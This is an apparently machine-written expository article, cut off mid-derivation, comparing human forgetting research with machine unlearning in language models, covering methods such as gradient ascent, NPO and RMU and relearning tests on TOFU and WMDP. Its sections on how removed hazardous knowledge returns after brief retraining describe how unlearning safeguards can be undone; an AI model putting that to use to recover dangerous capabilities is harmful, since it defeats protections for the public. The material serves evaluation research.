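# Human forgetting and machine unlearning: savings, suppression and the return of memories

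## Stored and accessible memory, and what machine unlearning tries to do

Forgetting is the loss of the ability to recall or use something learned earlier. Psychologists have studied it by experiment since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus published tests of his own memory. Machine unlearning, an idea that dates from 2015, means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. Most current work on it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

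People often relearn quickly what they seem to have forgotten, and memories that they suppressed may come back. Similarly, a little further training often restores knowledge that a language model stopped showing after unlearning. In both cases, a wrong answer may mean either that the memory is gone or that it is still stored but the question did not retrieve it.

### Availability and accessibility

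Psychologists call a memory available if it is still stored, and accessible if a given cue can retrieve it now. The terms come from Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, which reports an experiment with 929 Toronto high school students. The students heard recorded lists of 12, 24 or 48 words. Each category name, such as weapons, was followed by one, two or four members of the category, such as bomb and cannon. Students knew they had to remember only the members. Immediately afterwards, half of each class got a sheet of blank numbered lines, and the other half got a sheet with the category names printed on it.

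Students who had the category names recalled more words on every list, although the difference was not statistically significant on the easiest one (twelve words in three categories). The gap was widest for 48 words from 48 different categories, at 19.8 words (126%), or roughly 35 words with the names and 16 without.

Both halves of a class heard the same tape under the same instructions before seeing their answer sheets, so they must have had the same words in storage. The category names given to one half as cues could still have helped by prompting lucky guesses. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on a list of 24 words in six categories, where the cues gave their smallest reliable benefit. Students with cues wrote down 3.1 more words each than students without. Based on published word-association norms, guessing would have made only about 0.16 of those extra words correct, but the actual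 gain in correct words was 1.7. The cues helped students recall words from categories they would otherwise have missed entirely. Once a student had recalled at least one word from a category, the average number recalled from it was 2.32 with or without the printed names.

The students with blank sheets then tried again with the category names. They recovered many of the missing words but still recalled slightly fewer than the students who had the names from the start. Tulving and Pearlstone allowed that some traces may decay within minutes, or that later words may erase them, but they claimed that nobody can infer what is available from what is accessible.

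### Ways of testing for a memory

A single kind of test can miss a memory, just as a single cue can. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork (1988), in *Measures of Memory*, call a test direct when its instructions refer to the past event. Recall and recognition are both direct tests. In recall, people produce the items themselves, with or without cues. Recognition requires them to pick out the items they met earlier from new ones. The instructions for an indirect test mention only the current task, and people show memory by performing better than they would without the earlier experience. Relearning is indirect under this scheme if nobody tells the learners that they have studied the list before.

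Recognition tests usually detect more memories than recall tests do. For example, someone who can't produce a name may still spot it on a list. But there are exceptions. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had 16 people learn 48 word pairs perfectly. They then failed to recognise about a tenth of the words, which means the partner word had been a better cue than the word itself.

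Relearning can reveal memories that both recall and recognition miss. In *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, Groninger and Groninger (1980) taught 35 students twenty number-noun pairs and tested them two to four weeks later, when they failed to recall over 80% of the pairs. Among the pairs that a student could neither recall nor recognise, the experimenters kept about half intact and matched the numbers in the rest with different nouns. After seeing the pairs once more, students recalled 38% of the intact pairs and 25% of the rearranged ones. Some memory of the old pairs had survived and produced savings, meaning that students needed less effort to learn them again. Studies from 1922 and 1957 had found recognition more sensitive than relearning, so the order depends partly on method, although Groninger and Groninger had deliberately designed their procedure to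 favour recognition.

Richard Atkinson memorised word sequences for a dissertation in 1954 and later wondered whether any memory of them remained. In *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021), including Atkinson, tested this through relearning because it is a sensitive measure. Relearning the words after 67 years, Atkinson averaged 2.9 correct where the old order was intact and 1.6 where it was scrambled, and reported no awareness that any of them came from the dissertation. Maxcey and colleagues call the result only suggestive, which is right for a sample of one.

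The idea of a scale of sensitivity fits other indirect tests less well. Tulving, Schacter and Stark (1982), in *Priming Effects in Word-Fragment Completion Are Independent of Recognition Memory*, showed 24 people 96 words and tested them after an hour and again after a week. Over the week, correct recognition fell from 78% to 58% and false recognition rose from 23% to 33%. The participants also filled in fragments such as A--A--IN (assassin). They completed about 46% of the words they had studied and 31% of those they had not, and a week's delay made practically no difference. Their success also did not depend on whether they had just recognised the word. Tulving and colleagues suspected a separate memory system. Berry (2008) has since argued that a simple model with a single memory signal can produce many such differences between fragment completion and recognition, so these differences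 need not mean that the two tests rely on separate systems.

### Where a neural network keeps what it has learned

A language model's knowledge lies in its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly the units of the network affect one another. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The training program feeds in a stretch of text and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the true next word a low probability. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and changes each weight slightly in that direction. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, more selective set of texts. When a trained model processes a question, it uses its weights to turn the words, layer by layer, into long lists of numbers called hidden states, and it computes a probability for each possible next word from the last of these.

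A model usually stores facts in a distributed way, with many weights contributing to each fact and each weight contributing to many facts. An engineer therefore cannot delete someone's birthday from a model the way they would delete a row from a table, and trying to change one fact tends to disturb others.

In psychologists' terms, a model's weights determine what is available, while what is accessible depends on both the weights and the question. Asking a trained model a question does not change its weights, whereas Maxcey and colleagues note that retrieval in people always modifies the memory.

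### What unlearning asks for

Machine unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence developers want to remove, and a retain set, which is everything else. The standard for success is a reference model, the one developers would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), defines exact unlearning strictly. Because training involves chance, it yields a probability distribution over possible weights. Exact unlearning must yield the same distribution as retraining without the forget set, so matching answers on a finite list of questions is not enough.

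The reference model may still answer some questions about the forget set correctly, by luck or by inference from the retain set, and the ideal unlearned model does exactly as well.

*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) points out that retraining a large model for each request is far too expensive, so researchers work with small sets of invented facts. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions and answers about fictitious authors. A team can fine-tune one model on all the authors and another, which serves as the reference, on all except those in the forget set, at modest expense.

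Outside the laboratory, the forget set and the retain set are less clearly defined. Developers often cannot use the whole retain set because of storage, privacy or access limits, so *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) substitutes a mix of general text and texts close in subject to the forget set. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the retain set in effect defines what a model should forget, since it sets the limits of the target. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, consider regulators and customers who want a topic or an ability removed but have never seen the training data. For such requests, there is no retrained model to compare the result against.

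Most methods fine-tune the original model to minimize a weighted sum of two losses, J = a·F + b·R. R is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and F is a quantity that falls as the model's memory of the forget set weakens. Some methods add a penalty for moving away from the original weights. The main families of methods differ in their choice of F.

Gradient ascent takes F to be the ordinary loss on the forget set with its sign reversed, so each training step makes the true answers less probable. Because the loss has no upper limit, the process has no natural stopping point and can ruin the model's ability to write anything at all. A common variant, GradDiff, includes the retain term to limit the damage.

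Preference-style penalties limit this. Developers commonly train chatbots on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), or NPO, treats every answer in the forget set as the worse one, with no better answer to pair it with. Let r be the answer's present probability divided by its probability in the original model. NPO uses the forget term F = (2/β)·log(1 + r^β), averaged over the forget set, where β is a positive setting. Each example's gradient is therefore 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times what it would be under gradient ascent. At the start r is 1, so the two methods have equal gradients. With β at 1, an answer that has dropped to a tenth of its original probability gets only 0.18 of the gradient. As β approaches zero, this reduction disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*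 (2025) notes. Xu and colleagues report that on TOFU, versions of NPO lost less general ability than gradient ascent for the same amount of forgetting. However, the forget term depends only on the output's probability, which can be low while much of the information remains in the weights.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which steers a model's hidden states. At a chosen layer, fine-tuning moves the hidden states for forget-set texts towards a fixed random vector, while keeping those for retain-set texts close to their values in the original model. On forget-set texts, later layers therefore receive noise instead of the beginnings of an answer. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity and largely preserved the score on MMLU, a broad test of general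 knowledge. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) objects that nobody can interpret the weight changes that RMU makes. Inspecting them will not settle whether a fact is gone or just no longer reaches the output.

These methods are no longer new, but they remain the usual points of comparison. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited 398 published models unlearned with eight methods, including GradDiff, NPO and RMU. In 85% of these models, a readout of hidden states showed more trace of the forgotten authors than it did in the retrained reference model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression, in which the output stops but the knowledge may persist.

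### Privacy, copyright and dangerous knowledge

How much a remaining trace matters depends on why somebody wanted the knowledge removed. In privacy cases, the request may come from a person invoking the European Union's right to be forgotten or its Californian counterpart. The retrained reference model is the natural standard here, because nobody should be able to tell from the model that the record was ever in the training data. Forgetting too much also fails this standard, because unusually poor performance on one person's data is a sign that something happened to it. Xu and colleagues describe a matched comparison on TOFU in which GradDiff suppressed its target strongly but scored badly on privacy because it departed from the reference. Leaving privacy out of the total score reversed the ranking in GradDiff's favour.

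Copyright complaints centre on reproduction. The MUSE benchmark, which uses Harry Potter books and BBC news stories, scores word-for-word reproduction separately from knowledge of the content, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). A publisher might reasonably accept a model that can outline a plot, which it could have learned from reviews, so long as it no longer reproduces passages from the book.

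The standard for unlearning is hardest to meet when the target is dangerous knowledge. WMDP, the benchmark that Li and colleagues introduced alongside RMU, has about 3,700 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It tests a model's answers, which are only an indirect measure of harmful acts. The purpose is to limit what a determined user can extract, so a model that fails every question but passes after brief further training has not met it. Even the retrained reference model could fall short if it can work out a dangerous answer from harmless science.

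Researchers probe this with a relearning test, in which they briefly train an unlearned model and see how fast the removed knowledge returns. Song and colleagues also give the reference model the same training. They count only the unlearned model's recovery beyond the reference model's as a return of knowledge, and treat the rest as new learning.

### Judging an analogy with human memory

Comparisons with human forgetting already appear in the unlearning literature. Tan and Gong argue that removing concepts, rather than individual training examples, is closer to the way people forget. In *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, Xu and Strohmer (2025) propose a method that reduces what a model's behaviour reveals about a removed record while preserving the model's usefulness. They find support for it in experiments where people repeatedly stop a memory from coming to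 mind, in experiments where people are told to forget, and in attempts to alter memories just after retrieval. Psychologists explain these effects in different ways, so one formula can hardly match them all except loosely. The resemblance lies in the outcome, a memory that has become harder to detect. Berry's caution applies more strongly here. If different results on two tests cannot establish that one person has two memory systems, similar behaviour in a person and a network is weak evidence of a common mechanism.

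*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports on a model that unlearned TOFU facts in English. The model met the benchmark's criterion for forgetting when the questions were in English, Spanish, Italian or Hindi spelled in Latin letters, but not when they were in Hindi's own script. The Hindi script served as a different cue and exposed what the other questions had missed, much as the category names did in Toronto.

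But the Toronto students had stored each word and couldn't reach it. If the same thing happened in the network, it would still hold a single, intact association that the English question no longer reaches. Alternatively, the model might have stored the fact twice, in connections used for the Latin alphabet and in others used for the Hindi script, and unlearning in English might have destroyed the first copy. If access is only blocked, the model should need less training to recover the English answers than the retrained reference model needs to learn them. If the English copy was destroyed, the model should have little or no head start, and any it had would come from the Hindi copy.

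The same three questions apply to every parallel between human forgetting and machine unlearning. What process produces the effect in people? What would have to be true of a network's weights and hidden states for the same process to occur there? And what would we observe in an unlearned model if that process were at work, but not if a rival process had produced the same outward result?

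## Savings: relearning what seems forgotten

Savings is the share of the original learning effort that a learner avoids when relearning something. Ebbinghaus based nearly all of his 1885 experiments on it, and researchers now use versions of it to test unlearned models.

### Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve

Ebbinghaus first tried learning poems, but they evoked such varied meanings that he switched to nonsense syllables. To measure the forgetting curve, he learned lists of eight rows, each with thirteen syllables. He read each row aloud at 0.4 seconds per syllable and repeated it until he could recite it correctly twice in succession. After a delay, he relearned the list to the same standard.

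Let L be the time or number of repetitions that a list took at first, and L_t what it took after a delay t. Savings are then

Q(t) = (L − L_t)/L.

If a list took 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn a day later, savings are 5/25, or 20%. A score of zero means relearning took as long as learning, and 100% means the learner still knew the whole list.

The work took Ebbinghaus seven months. Murre and Dros repeated it in 75 days, with Dros, aged 22, as the only subject (*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, 2015). Dros spent about 70 hours learning and relearning 69 lists, and stopped working on a row once he had recited it correctly. Murre and Dros also recovered the results of a little-known German replication with two subjects, Mack and Seitz.

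| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58.2% | 54.4% | 44.2% | 47.2% |
| 1 hour | 44.2% | 43.2% | 32.5% | 37.3% |
| 9 hours | 35.8% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 27.6% |
| 1 day | 33.7% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 31.7% |
| 2 days | 27.8% | 36.5% | 28.6% | 23.0% |
| 6 days | 25.4% | 30.9% | 20.5% | 16.8% |
| 31 days | 21.1% | 25.8% | 20.1% | 4.1% |

All four people forgot quickly at first and then much more slowly. Ebbinghaus's savings fell by 42 percentage points in the first 20 minutes, but by only 13 between day 1 and day 31.

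The figures for Dros measure savings in repetitions. Measured in seconds, his savings fell from 42% to 9%, and two of his ten lists took longer to relearn after 31 days than they had first taken to learn. He had studied those lists early in the project, when he was still learning quickly. Correcting for his gradual slowdown raises the last figure in the table to about 14%, still below the other three.

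### What the score measures

Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, argue that savings directly measures how much of a memory survives. Suppose that study strengthens a memory at a constant rate ν. First learning then builds a strength of νL, just enough to meet the criterion. After a delay, only a fraction f(t) of that strength remains. Relearning adds νL_t, and together the two must reach the old level:

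νL·f(t) + νL_t = νL.

Dividing by νL and rearranging gives (L − L_t)/L = f(t). Savings therefore equals the surviving fraction, whatever the shape of the forgetting curve and whether the learner had to get 30% or 100% of the list right. The drop in recall scores, however, can depend on how well the material was learned. If the chance of recall is proportional to strength, well-learned material loses more percentage points than poorly learned material over the same period, even when both lose the same fraction of their strength.

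Murre and Chessa checked the assumption of a constant rate against another of Ebbinghaus's experiments, in which he read lists a fixed number of times, from 0 to 64, and learned them fully the next day. Under this assumption, the second day should take L − Q·L₁, where L is the time he needed for lists he had not read beforehand (1,270 seconds), L₁ is the time spent on the first day, and Q is the fraction of that time saved a day later (33.7%, taken from the forgetting curve). For lists he had read 32 times, the formula predicts about 837 seconds, and he needed 863. Without any fitting, the formula explains 99.75% of the variation across the eight conditions.

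The proof also requires the learner to be equally fast on both occasions. If practice has multiplied the learning rate by k, the formula becomes Q = 1 − (1 − f)/k. When k is 1.25 and nothing remains of the old memory, the learner still shows savings of 20%. Ebbinghaus knew that people improve at learning syllables, so he practised for a long time before he started. Dros worked through 33 practice lists.

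Following a 1985 review by the psychologist Thomas Nelson, Murre and Chessa give this improvement with practice as one reason researchers largely abandoned savings. Scores were also unreliable when learners had to reach perfection, a problem later researchers avoided by stopping at, say, 50% or 80% correct. The sizes of two savings scores are comparable only if learning is linear. Murre and Dros add that the method cannot measure forgetting of very easy material, because something learned in one repetition cannot be relearned in fewer.

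### Nelson's control for practice

Nelson had already found a way to separate the effects of memory from those of practice. In experiments published in 1971 and 1978, people learned pairs of numbers and nouns and came back weeks later. Nelson then had them relearn some of the forgotten pairs unchanged, and compared these with pairs in which an old number now had a different noun. People were equally practised for both kinds and had seen all the numbers and nouns before, so only a memory of the original pairing could give the unchanged pairs an advantage. People did relearn the unchanged pairs better, and the 1978 paper reported this advantage even for pairs they had failed to recognise.

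In Groninger and Groninger's study, students recalled 38% of the unchanged pairs and 25% of the rearranged ones. About two thirds of that 38% was what the students could learn from a single exposure, so without the rearranged pairs as a control, a reader might have credited all of it to old memories.

A surviving memory of the old noun may help with the unchanged pair and interfere with the new one. Both effects widen the gap, so the 13-point difference is not an exact measure of how strong the old memories were. But neither effect could occur if the old pairing had left no trace.

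### A forgotten first language

Children adopted abroad often lose their first language completely. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of adults who were born in Korea and adopted by Swedish families. The adoptees relearned Korean sound contrasts faster than other Swedish speakers learned them, but were worse at judging Korean grammar. Apparently, only their memory for sounds had survived.

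Psychologists often attribute such traces to a critical period, a stage of childhood in which the brain is unusually open to change. To test whether ordinary learning could produce them without one, Plantinga and colleagues trained speech-recognition networks on one language and then switched abruptly to another. The networks had no developmental stage like childhood, and the experimenters controlled their learning rate throughout.

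In one condition, a network trained on German and then on French lost its German within 4,000 training updates. Its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word fell to 25.9%, about the same as its accuracy on shuffled audio (25.4%). Yet the networks relearned their lost first languages 14% faster than networks never trained on them. They were also faster than networks first trained on a related language, a control for practice much like Nelson's. The advantage shrank or disappeared when the experimenters replaced the earliest layers with those of a network that lacked the early exposure. Traces of the old language were concentrated in those layers, which process basic features of sound.

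Another result shows why a control is needed. After training on German, the network needed 30% fewer updates to reach 80% accuracy in French than a network that began with French. It had no earlier training in French, so a naive calculation would give savings of 30% for a language it could not have forgotten.

### Savings in neural networks

Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg brought the measure to connectionism, the study of the mind through artificial neural networks, in their 1989 paper *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*. Other researchers had found that a network trained on one set of items and then on another performed terribly on the first set. Hetherington and Seidenberg trained such a network on the first set again and found that it relearned quickly, so it had lost less than its wrong answers suggested.

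Machine unlearning researchers adopted the same idea under the name "relearn time". The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines this as the number of passes through the removed data that an unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on it. The Anamnesis Index, which the survey also covers, stops the count once the model is within a chosen margin of that accuracy, much as memory researchers lowered their criterion. It then divides this relearn time by that of a model trained without the data. Subtracting the index from one gives savings. More recent tests often fix the amount of training instead and compare how much each model gains.

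In an invented example, developers make a model unlearn facts about fictitious authors, then train it on those facts again until it gets 80% of them right, which takes 12 steps. A retrained reference model, which was never trained on the facts, needs 40 steps to reach 80% with the same settings. Savings are (40 − 12)/40, or 70%.

The reference model's 40 steps replace Ebbinghaus's L, because nobody records how much training a language model originally needed to learn a particular fact. Psychologists have the same difficulty with knowledge that people acquired outside the laboratory. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, asked people general questions, such as the capital of Australia, and examined whether a feeling of knowing an unrecalled answer predicted how well people would relearn it. They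 could do this by comparing answers, without a record of the original learning.

If the unlearned model in the example had needed 50 steps, savings would be −25%. The model could still have the information stored, so this result alone would not show that unlearning had worked especially well. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network that learned to generate sequences from rules arranged in levels, lost some of the rules through fine-tuning, and was then trained on the original sequences again. At the lowest level, relearning took longer than learning from scratch, which the paper attributes to the need to undo the suppression. At every level, relearning also slowed as fine-tuning went on, and this began while a simple classifier could still read the relevant information from the hidden states almost perfectly.

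The proof that savings is a pure measure does not apply to neural networks either, because it assumes that strength grows in proportion to training, and at the same rate in relearning as in first learning. Networks rarely learn at a constant rate, and an unlearned model and its reference may learn at different speeds, so a savings score of 70% does not mean that 70% of the memory survives.

### Relearning tests with a retrained reference model

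Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, ran a relearning test on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with seven billion weights, on 4,000 questions and answers. They then made it unlearn 400 of these, the forget set, using several methods. One was their own, DareU, which rewards the model for answers that a separate classifier does not trace back to the forget set. Finally, they trained all the models on the forget set and recorded how far each one's score rose.

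The reference model gained most slowly. DareU came next, while models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training to reply "I don't know" recovered rapidly. This looks like savings for every method, but the models did not start from the same place. The score measures how much of the true answer's wording a model reproduces, and before relearning it stood as follows:

| Model | Overlap with true answers |
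|---|---|
| Original | 0.908 |
| Retrained reference | 0.381 |
| DareU | 0.407 |
| NPO | 0.286 |
| "I don't know" | 0.028 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 |

The reference model scored 0.381 without having learned the facts because a fluent wrong answer shares many words with the right one. When asked which book by an invented author showed the influence of his father's work as a radiologist, it repeated most of the question and made up a title. The model that had learned to refuse could therefore gain about 0.35 just by answering in full sentences again. After gradient ascent, the model produced only gibberish for the forget set, so part of its recovery must have come from relearning to write. The comparison between DareU and the reference is more informative because their starting scores were almost the same. DareU's faster gain suggests that some of the removed knowledge was still there.

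A low score after unlearning does not guarantee slow relearning. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) introduces a method that pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards uncertainty and stops once they are uncertain enough. On the largest TOFU forget set, a small Llama model afterwards gave the true answers an average probability of 0.009, against 0.116 for the reference. Its unlearning performance nevertheless worsened after a single training pass over the forget set. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that their method moves the weights just far enough to hide the data.

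Results from image generators differ even in direction. *UNO* (2025) trained unlearned models for 50 updates, counted how many more of their images fell into the forgotten class, and divided this by the increase in a reference model. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, every unlearned model regained less than the reference gained, which is negative savings in the terms used here. Savings were positive on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where every unlearned model regained more than the reference gained.

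The strongest warning against treating relearning as proof of a hidden memory comes from image classifiers. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applied an existing relearning test to reference models that had never been trained on a particular class of images. These models got none of those images right before the test and between 39% and 86% right afterwards, depending on the class, with an average of 70% over ten classes. Models that had unlearned the class through fine-tuning averaged 59%, so their improvement alone doesn't show that they had retained any memory of it. With a test that does not use the original data, the averages fell to 23% for the reference models and 15% for the unlearned ones.

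These comparisons indicate that some but not all unlearned models relearn faster than a model that never knew the material. Even a dramatic recovery may not reflect savings, because a model without that history might learn the material just as fast.

### Other reasons for fast relearning

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many tests add information to the model they examine. They showed this with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 invented authors, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and tested it on the others. Its accuracy improved significantly. Since Phi-1.5 could not have known any of these authors, it must have learned patterns that made the right options easier to guess. A relearning test on an unlearned model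 could produce the same improvement.

A prompt can carry a lot of information. Feng and colleagues examined a test that places an optimised string of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) before every question. They estimate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 needed to specify the answers that the model got right. The string therefore had room for the answers, but it was optimised on fewer than ten examples, so it could hardly have encoded hundreds of unrelated answers one by one. Their experiment gives better evidence that a prompt can carry information. They optimised a string on a copy of a model that had been trained on the test questions. The string raised the accuracy of the original model, which had not been trained on those questions, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

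Comparison with a retrained reference model deals with much of this problem, and the reference also had the same training on the retain set. But it did not go through unlearning, which may leave a model unusually easy or hard to train for reasons unrelated to any particular fact. The model that produced gibberish is an extreme case.

The format of the data matters too. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model with multiple-choice questions and another with running text, then retrained each on both formats. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when its format matched the one used in unlearning. The retrained models recovered roughly their original accuracy when scored by the probabilities of the letters A to D, but recovered less when scored by the probabilities of the answers' full text, especially after NPO. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also found an effect of form: retraining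 on sentences with a similar structure to the forget set restored more than retraining on sentences on the same topic. Part of what the models recover may therefore be a way of answering.

Finally, results depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tested rates that differed by a factor of ten, and one of its measures after relearning was more than thirty times as large at the highest rate as at the lowest. A high rate can also hide savings, because if the reference model learns everything in two steps, an unlearned model can save at most one. Murre and Dros describe the same problem with very easy syllables.

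### Nelson's control applied to a model

Rearranging pairs, as Nelson did, could address several of these problems at once. Developers could swap the answers to the forget-set questions between authors, so that one author has another's birthplace. They would train one copy of the unlearned model on the true facts and another on the rearranged ones, with the same format and learning rate, and do the same with the reference model. Copying the model makes this comparison cleaner than it could be in people, who carry the effects of learning one set over to the next.

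Suppose that the invented models from earlier needed these numbers of steps:

| Model | True facts | Rearranged facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 12 | 30 |
| Retrained reference | 40 | 50 |

Savings on the true facts alone were 70%. But the unlearned model also learned the rearranged facts faster than the reference, in 30 steps against 50, although neither model had been trained on them before, so it is quicker to train even on new facts. The reference learned the true facts in 40 steps, 10 fewer than the rearranged ones. It had not been trained on the true facts either, so they must be easier to guess, perhaps because an author's name hints at a birthplace.

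If the unlearned model had no memory of the true facts, we would expect the same ratio between the two sets, so it would need 30 × 40/50 = 24 steps to learn the true ones. It needed 12, so the corrected savings are (24 − 12)/24, or 50%. The remaining 20 points of the original score came from faster learning in general.

The same comparison can expose a memory that slows relearning. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular true answers, so an unlearned model might take 35 steps to learn the true facts but 30 to learn the rearranged ones. If the true facts were expected to take 24 steps, the savings score would be −46%. A model with no trace of the original pairings should not take longer to learn them than the rearranged ones. A developer who looked only at the steps for the true facts would miss this, see 35 against the reference model's 40, and conclude that almost nothing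 was left.

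## Relearning part of a set and recovering the rest

Savings concern the items that someone studies again, but relearning some items can also change memory for the others. Suppose a person has forgotten most of a foreign vocabulary and revises a tenth of it. Their memory for the rest may improve, get worse or stay the same. An improvement would be free-lunch learning, in which relearning some items brings back others that the person did not revise.

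If a developer retrains an unlearned model on part of a set of facts and the model recovers the rest, that would be stronger evidence than fast relearning that the facts had remained in the model. A model may relearn a fact quickly because it learns everything quickly. But if it recovers a fact that the retraining data neither contained nor implied, the fact must still have been in its weights.

### Evidence from people

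Stone, Hunkin and Hornby (2001), in *Predicting Spontaneous Recovery of Memory*, taught people where the letters were on a scrambled keyboard. After a period of forgetting, they relearned some of the letters, and their memory for the others improved too. Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, compare this with a control condition in which people learned something new instead and recovered less, so getting used to the task again cannot explain the whole gain. They also cite two studies of surface dyslexia, a disorder that makes irregularly spelled words hard to read, as evidence that people recover items they have not practised.

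Atkins (2001), in *What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew?*, came to the opposite conclusion. The paper compared two families of memory models. Optimisation models adjust all their connections together to reduce the error on a whole set of items, and they predict that relearning part of the set will help the rest. Additive models add each item separately to what is already stored. Atkins tested four additive models with the same procedure, and they predicted that relearning part of the set would harm memory for the rest. A new study broadly supported the additive models.

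A related procedure called part-set cueing also usually harms recall. Category names helped the Toronto students recall words, but words from the list itself can hinder recall. In part-set cueing, people study a list and then see some of its words as reminders. They often recall fewer of the remaining words than people who get no reminders, as Lehmer and Bäuml (2018) describe in *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*.

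Psychologists have offered several explanations for why reminders impair recall of the other words. The reminders may keep coming to mind and block the other words, or people may inhibit the other words while silently retrieving the reminders. Reminders in a random order may also disrupt the order in which people had planned to recall the list. The impairment is sometimes temporary. In experiments that Lehmer and Bäuml review, people who had learned a list thoroughly, with strong links between its words, recovered once the experimenter removed the reminders. The impairment persisted when people had studied the list in a single session and had not formed such links.

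Reminders can even help if enough time has passed. When people studied a list once and were tested 48 hours later, seeing part of the list improved their recall of the rest. Lehmer and Bäuml suggest that the reminders bring back the mental context in which people studied, which helps little after only a few minutes because people still have that context in mind. The position of the reminders matters too. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, mention an experiment in which people recalled a row of words better when the reminders were in their original places than when they were elsewhere.

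The keyboard participants also relearned letters in their original places after a delay, so a return of the old context might explain their improvement. The control condition does not rule this out, because learning something new would probably restore that context less well. Relearning does differ from cueing, however. When experimenters control the order of recall, showing the same words for further study instead of as reminders leaves memory for the other words about the same. The human evidence is therefore mixed. Even a clear case of free-lunch learning would not show how the brain stores the items, whereas researchers can inspect the weights of a neural network.

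### Fast and slow weights

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski first described the effect in a network in 1986. They used a Boltzmann machine, whose units switch on and off at random with probabilities that depend on the weights, and trained it to link 20 written words to their meanings. They then damaged the weights with noise and retrained the network on 18 of the words, and it improved on the other two as well.

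Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, found the same thing in a layered network closer to those in use today. They trained the network on 100 associations, each linking one random string of ten zeros and ones to another, until it got all of them right. They then trained it on five new associations without rehearsing the old ones, which damaged its performance on the original 100. When they retrained it on 50 of these, the other 50 improved almost as much early in the retraining, although the two halves were related only by chance. The result held even when they retrained the network on only ten of the 100.

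Each connection in this network had two weights, whose sum determined its effect. The slow weight changed gradually and held long-term knowledge. The fast weight changed more readily but shrank by 1% after every update. During retraining, the fast weights cancelled out the changes that learning the five new associations had made to the slow weights, so the sums came close to their old values. Once the fast weights had shrunk away, the new associations returned.

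Hinton and Plaut compare this to correcting a camera that is out of focus. Someone who has a sharp and a blurred photograph of the same computer screen can work out how the camera blurs images, and then correct its blurred photographs of other screens. In the network, the retrained associations provide the sharp and blurred pair, and the correction works for the rest because all the associations depend on the same damaged weights.

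Hinton and Plaut point out that the recovery would also occur without fast weights. If the relearning took place in the slow weights, the recovery would last, but it would disturb the newer associations more.

They also calculated how large the effect should be at the start of retraining, in a simple network without hidden layers. When the inputs are random zeros and ones, a small retraining step on one association improves another, on average, by a quarter as much as a step on that other association would. If the network retrains on 50 associations, one left out of retraining therefore gains 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units. A retrained one gains 1 unit from its own retraining and 49 × 0.25 from the others, or 13.25 in total, so the one left out gains 0.94 times as much. With ten retrained associations, the ratio is 2.5/3.25, or 0.77.

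The benefit weakens as retraining continues. Hinton and Plaut expected a well-designed experiment to settle whether the benefit occurs in people, but they foresaw two difficulties. With enough training, networks tend to use different units for unrelated items, so the items share less. Even if the unpractised memories improved, people might fail to show it because the freshly practised answers come to mind first.

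### Why relearning can undo random damage

Stone and Jupp (2007) worked out what happens when relearning is complete in a linear network with n weights, w, and a single output. An input x is a list of n numbers, and the output x·w is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The network has at least as many weights as associations, so it can learn all of them perfectly.

Two associations are enough to see the mechanism. Let w₀ be the weights after learning, and suppose that forgetting changes them to w₀ + v. The output for the first association is now wrong by e₁ = x₁·v, and the output for the second is wrong by e₂ = x₂·v. Relearning the second association by gradient descent can only add or subtract multiples of x₂, and it stops when e₂ has gone. This changes the error on the first association to

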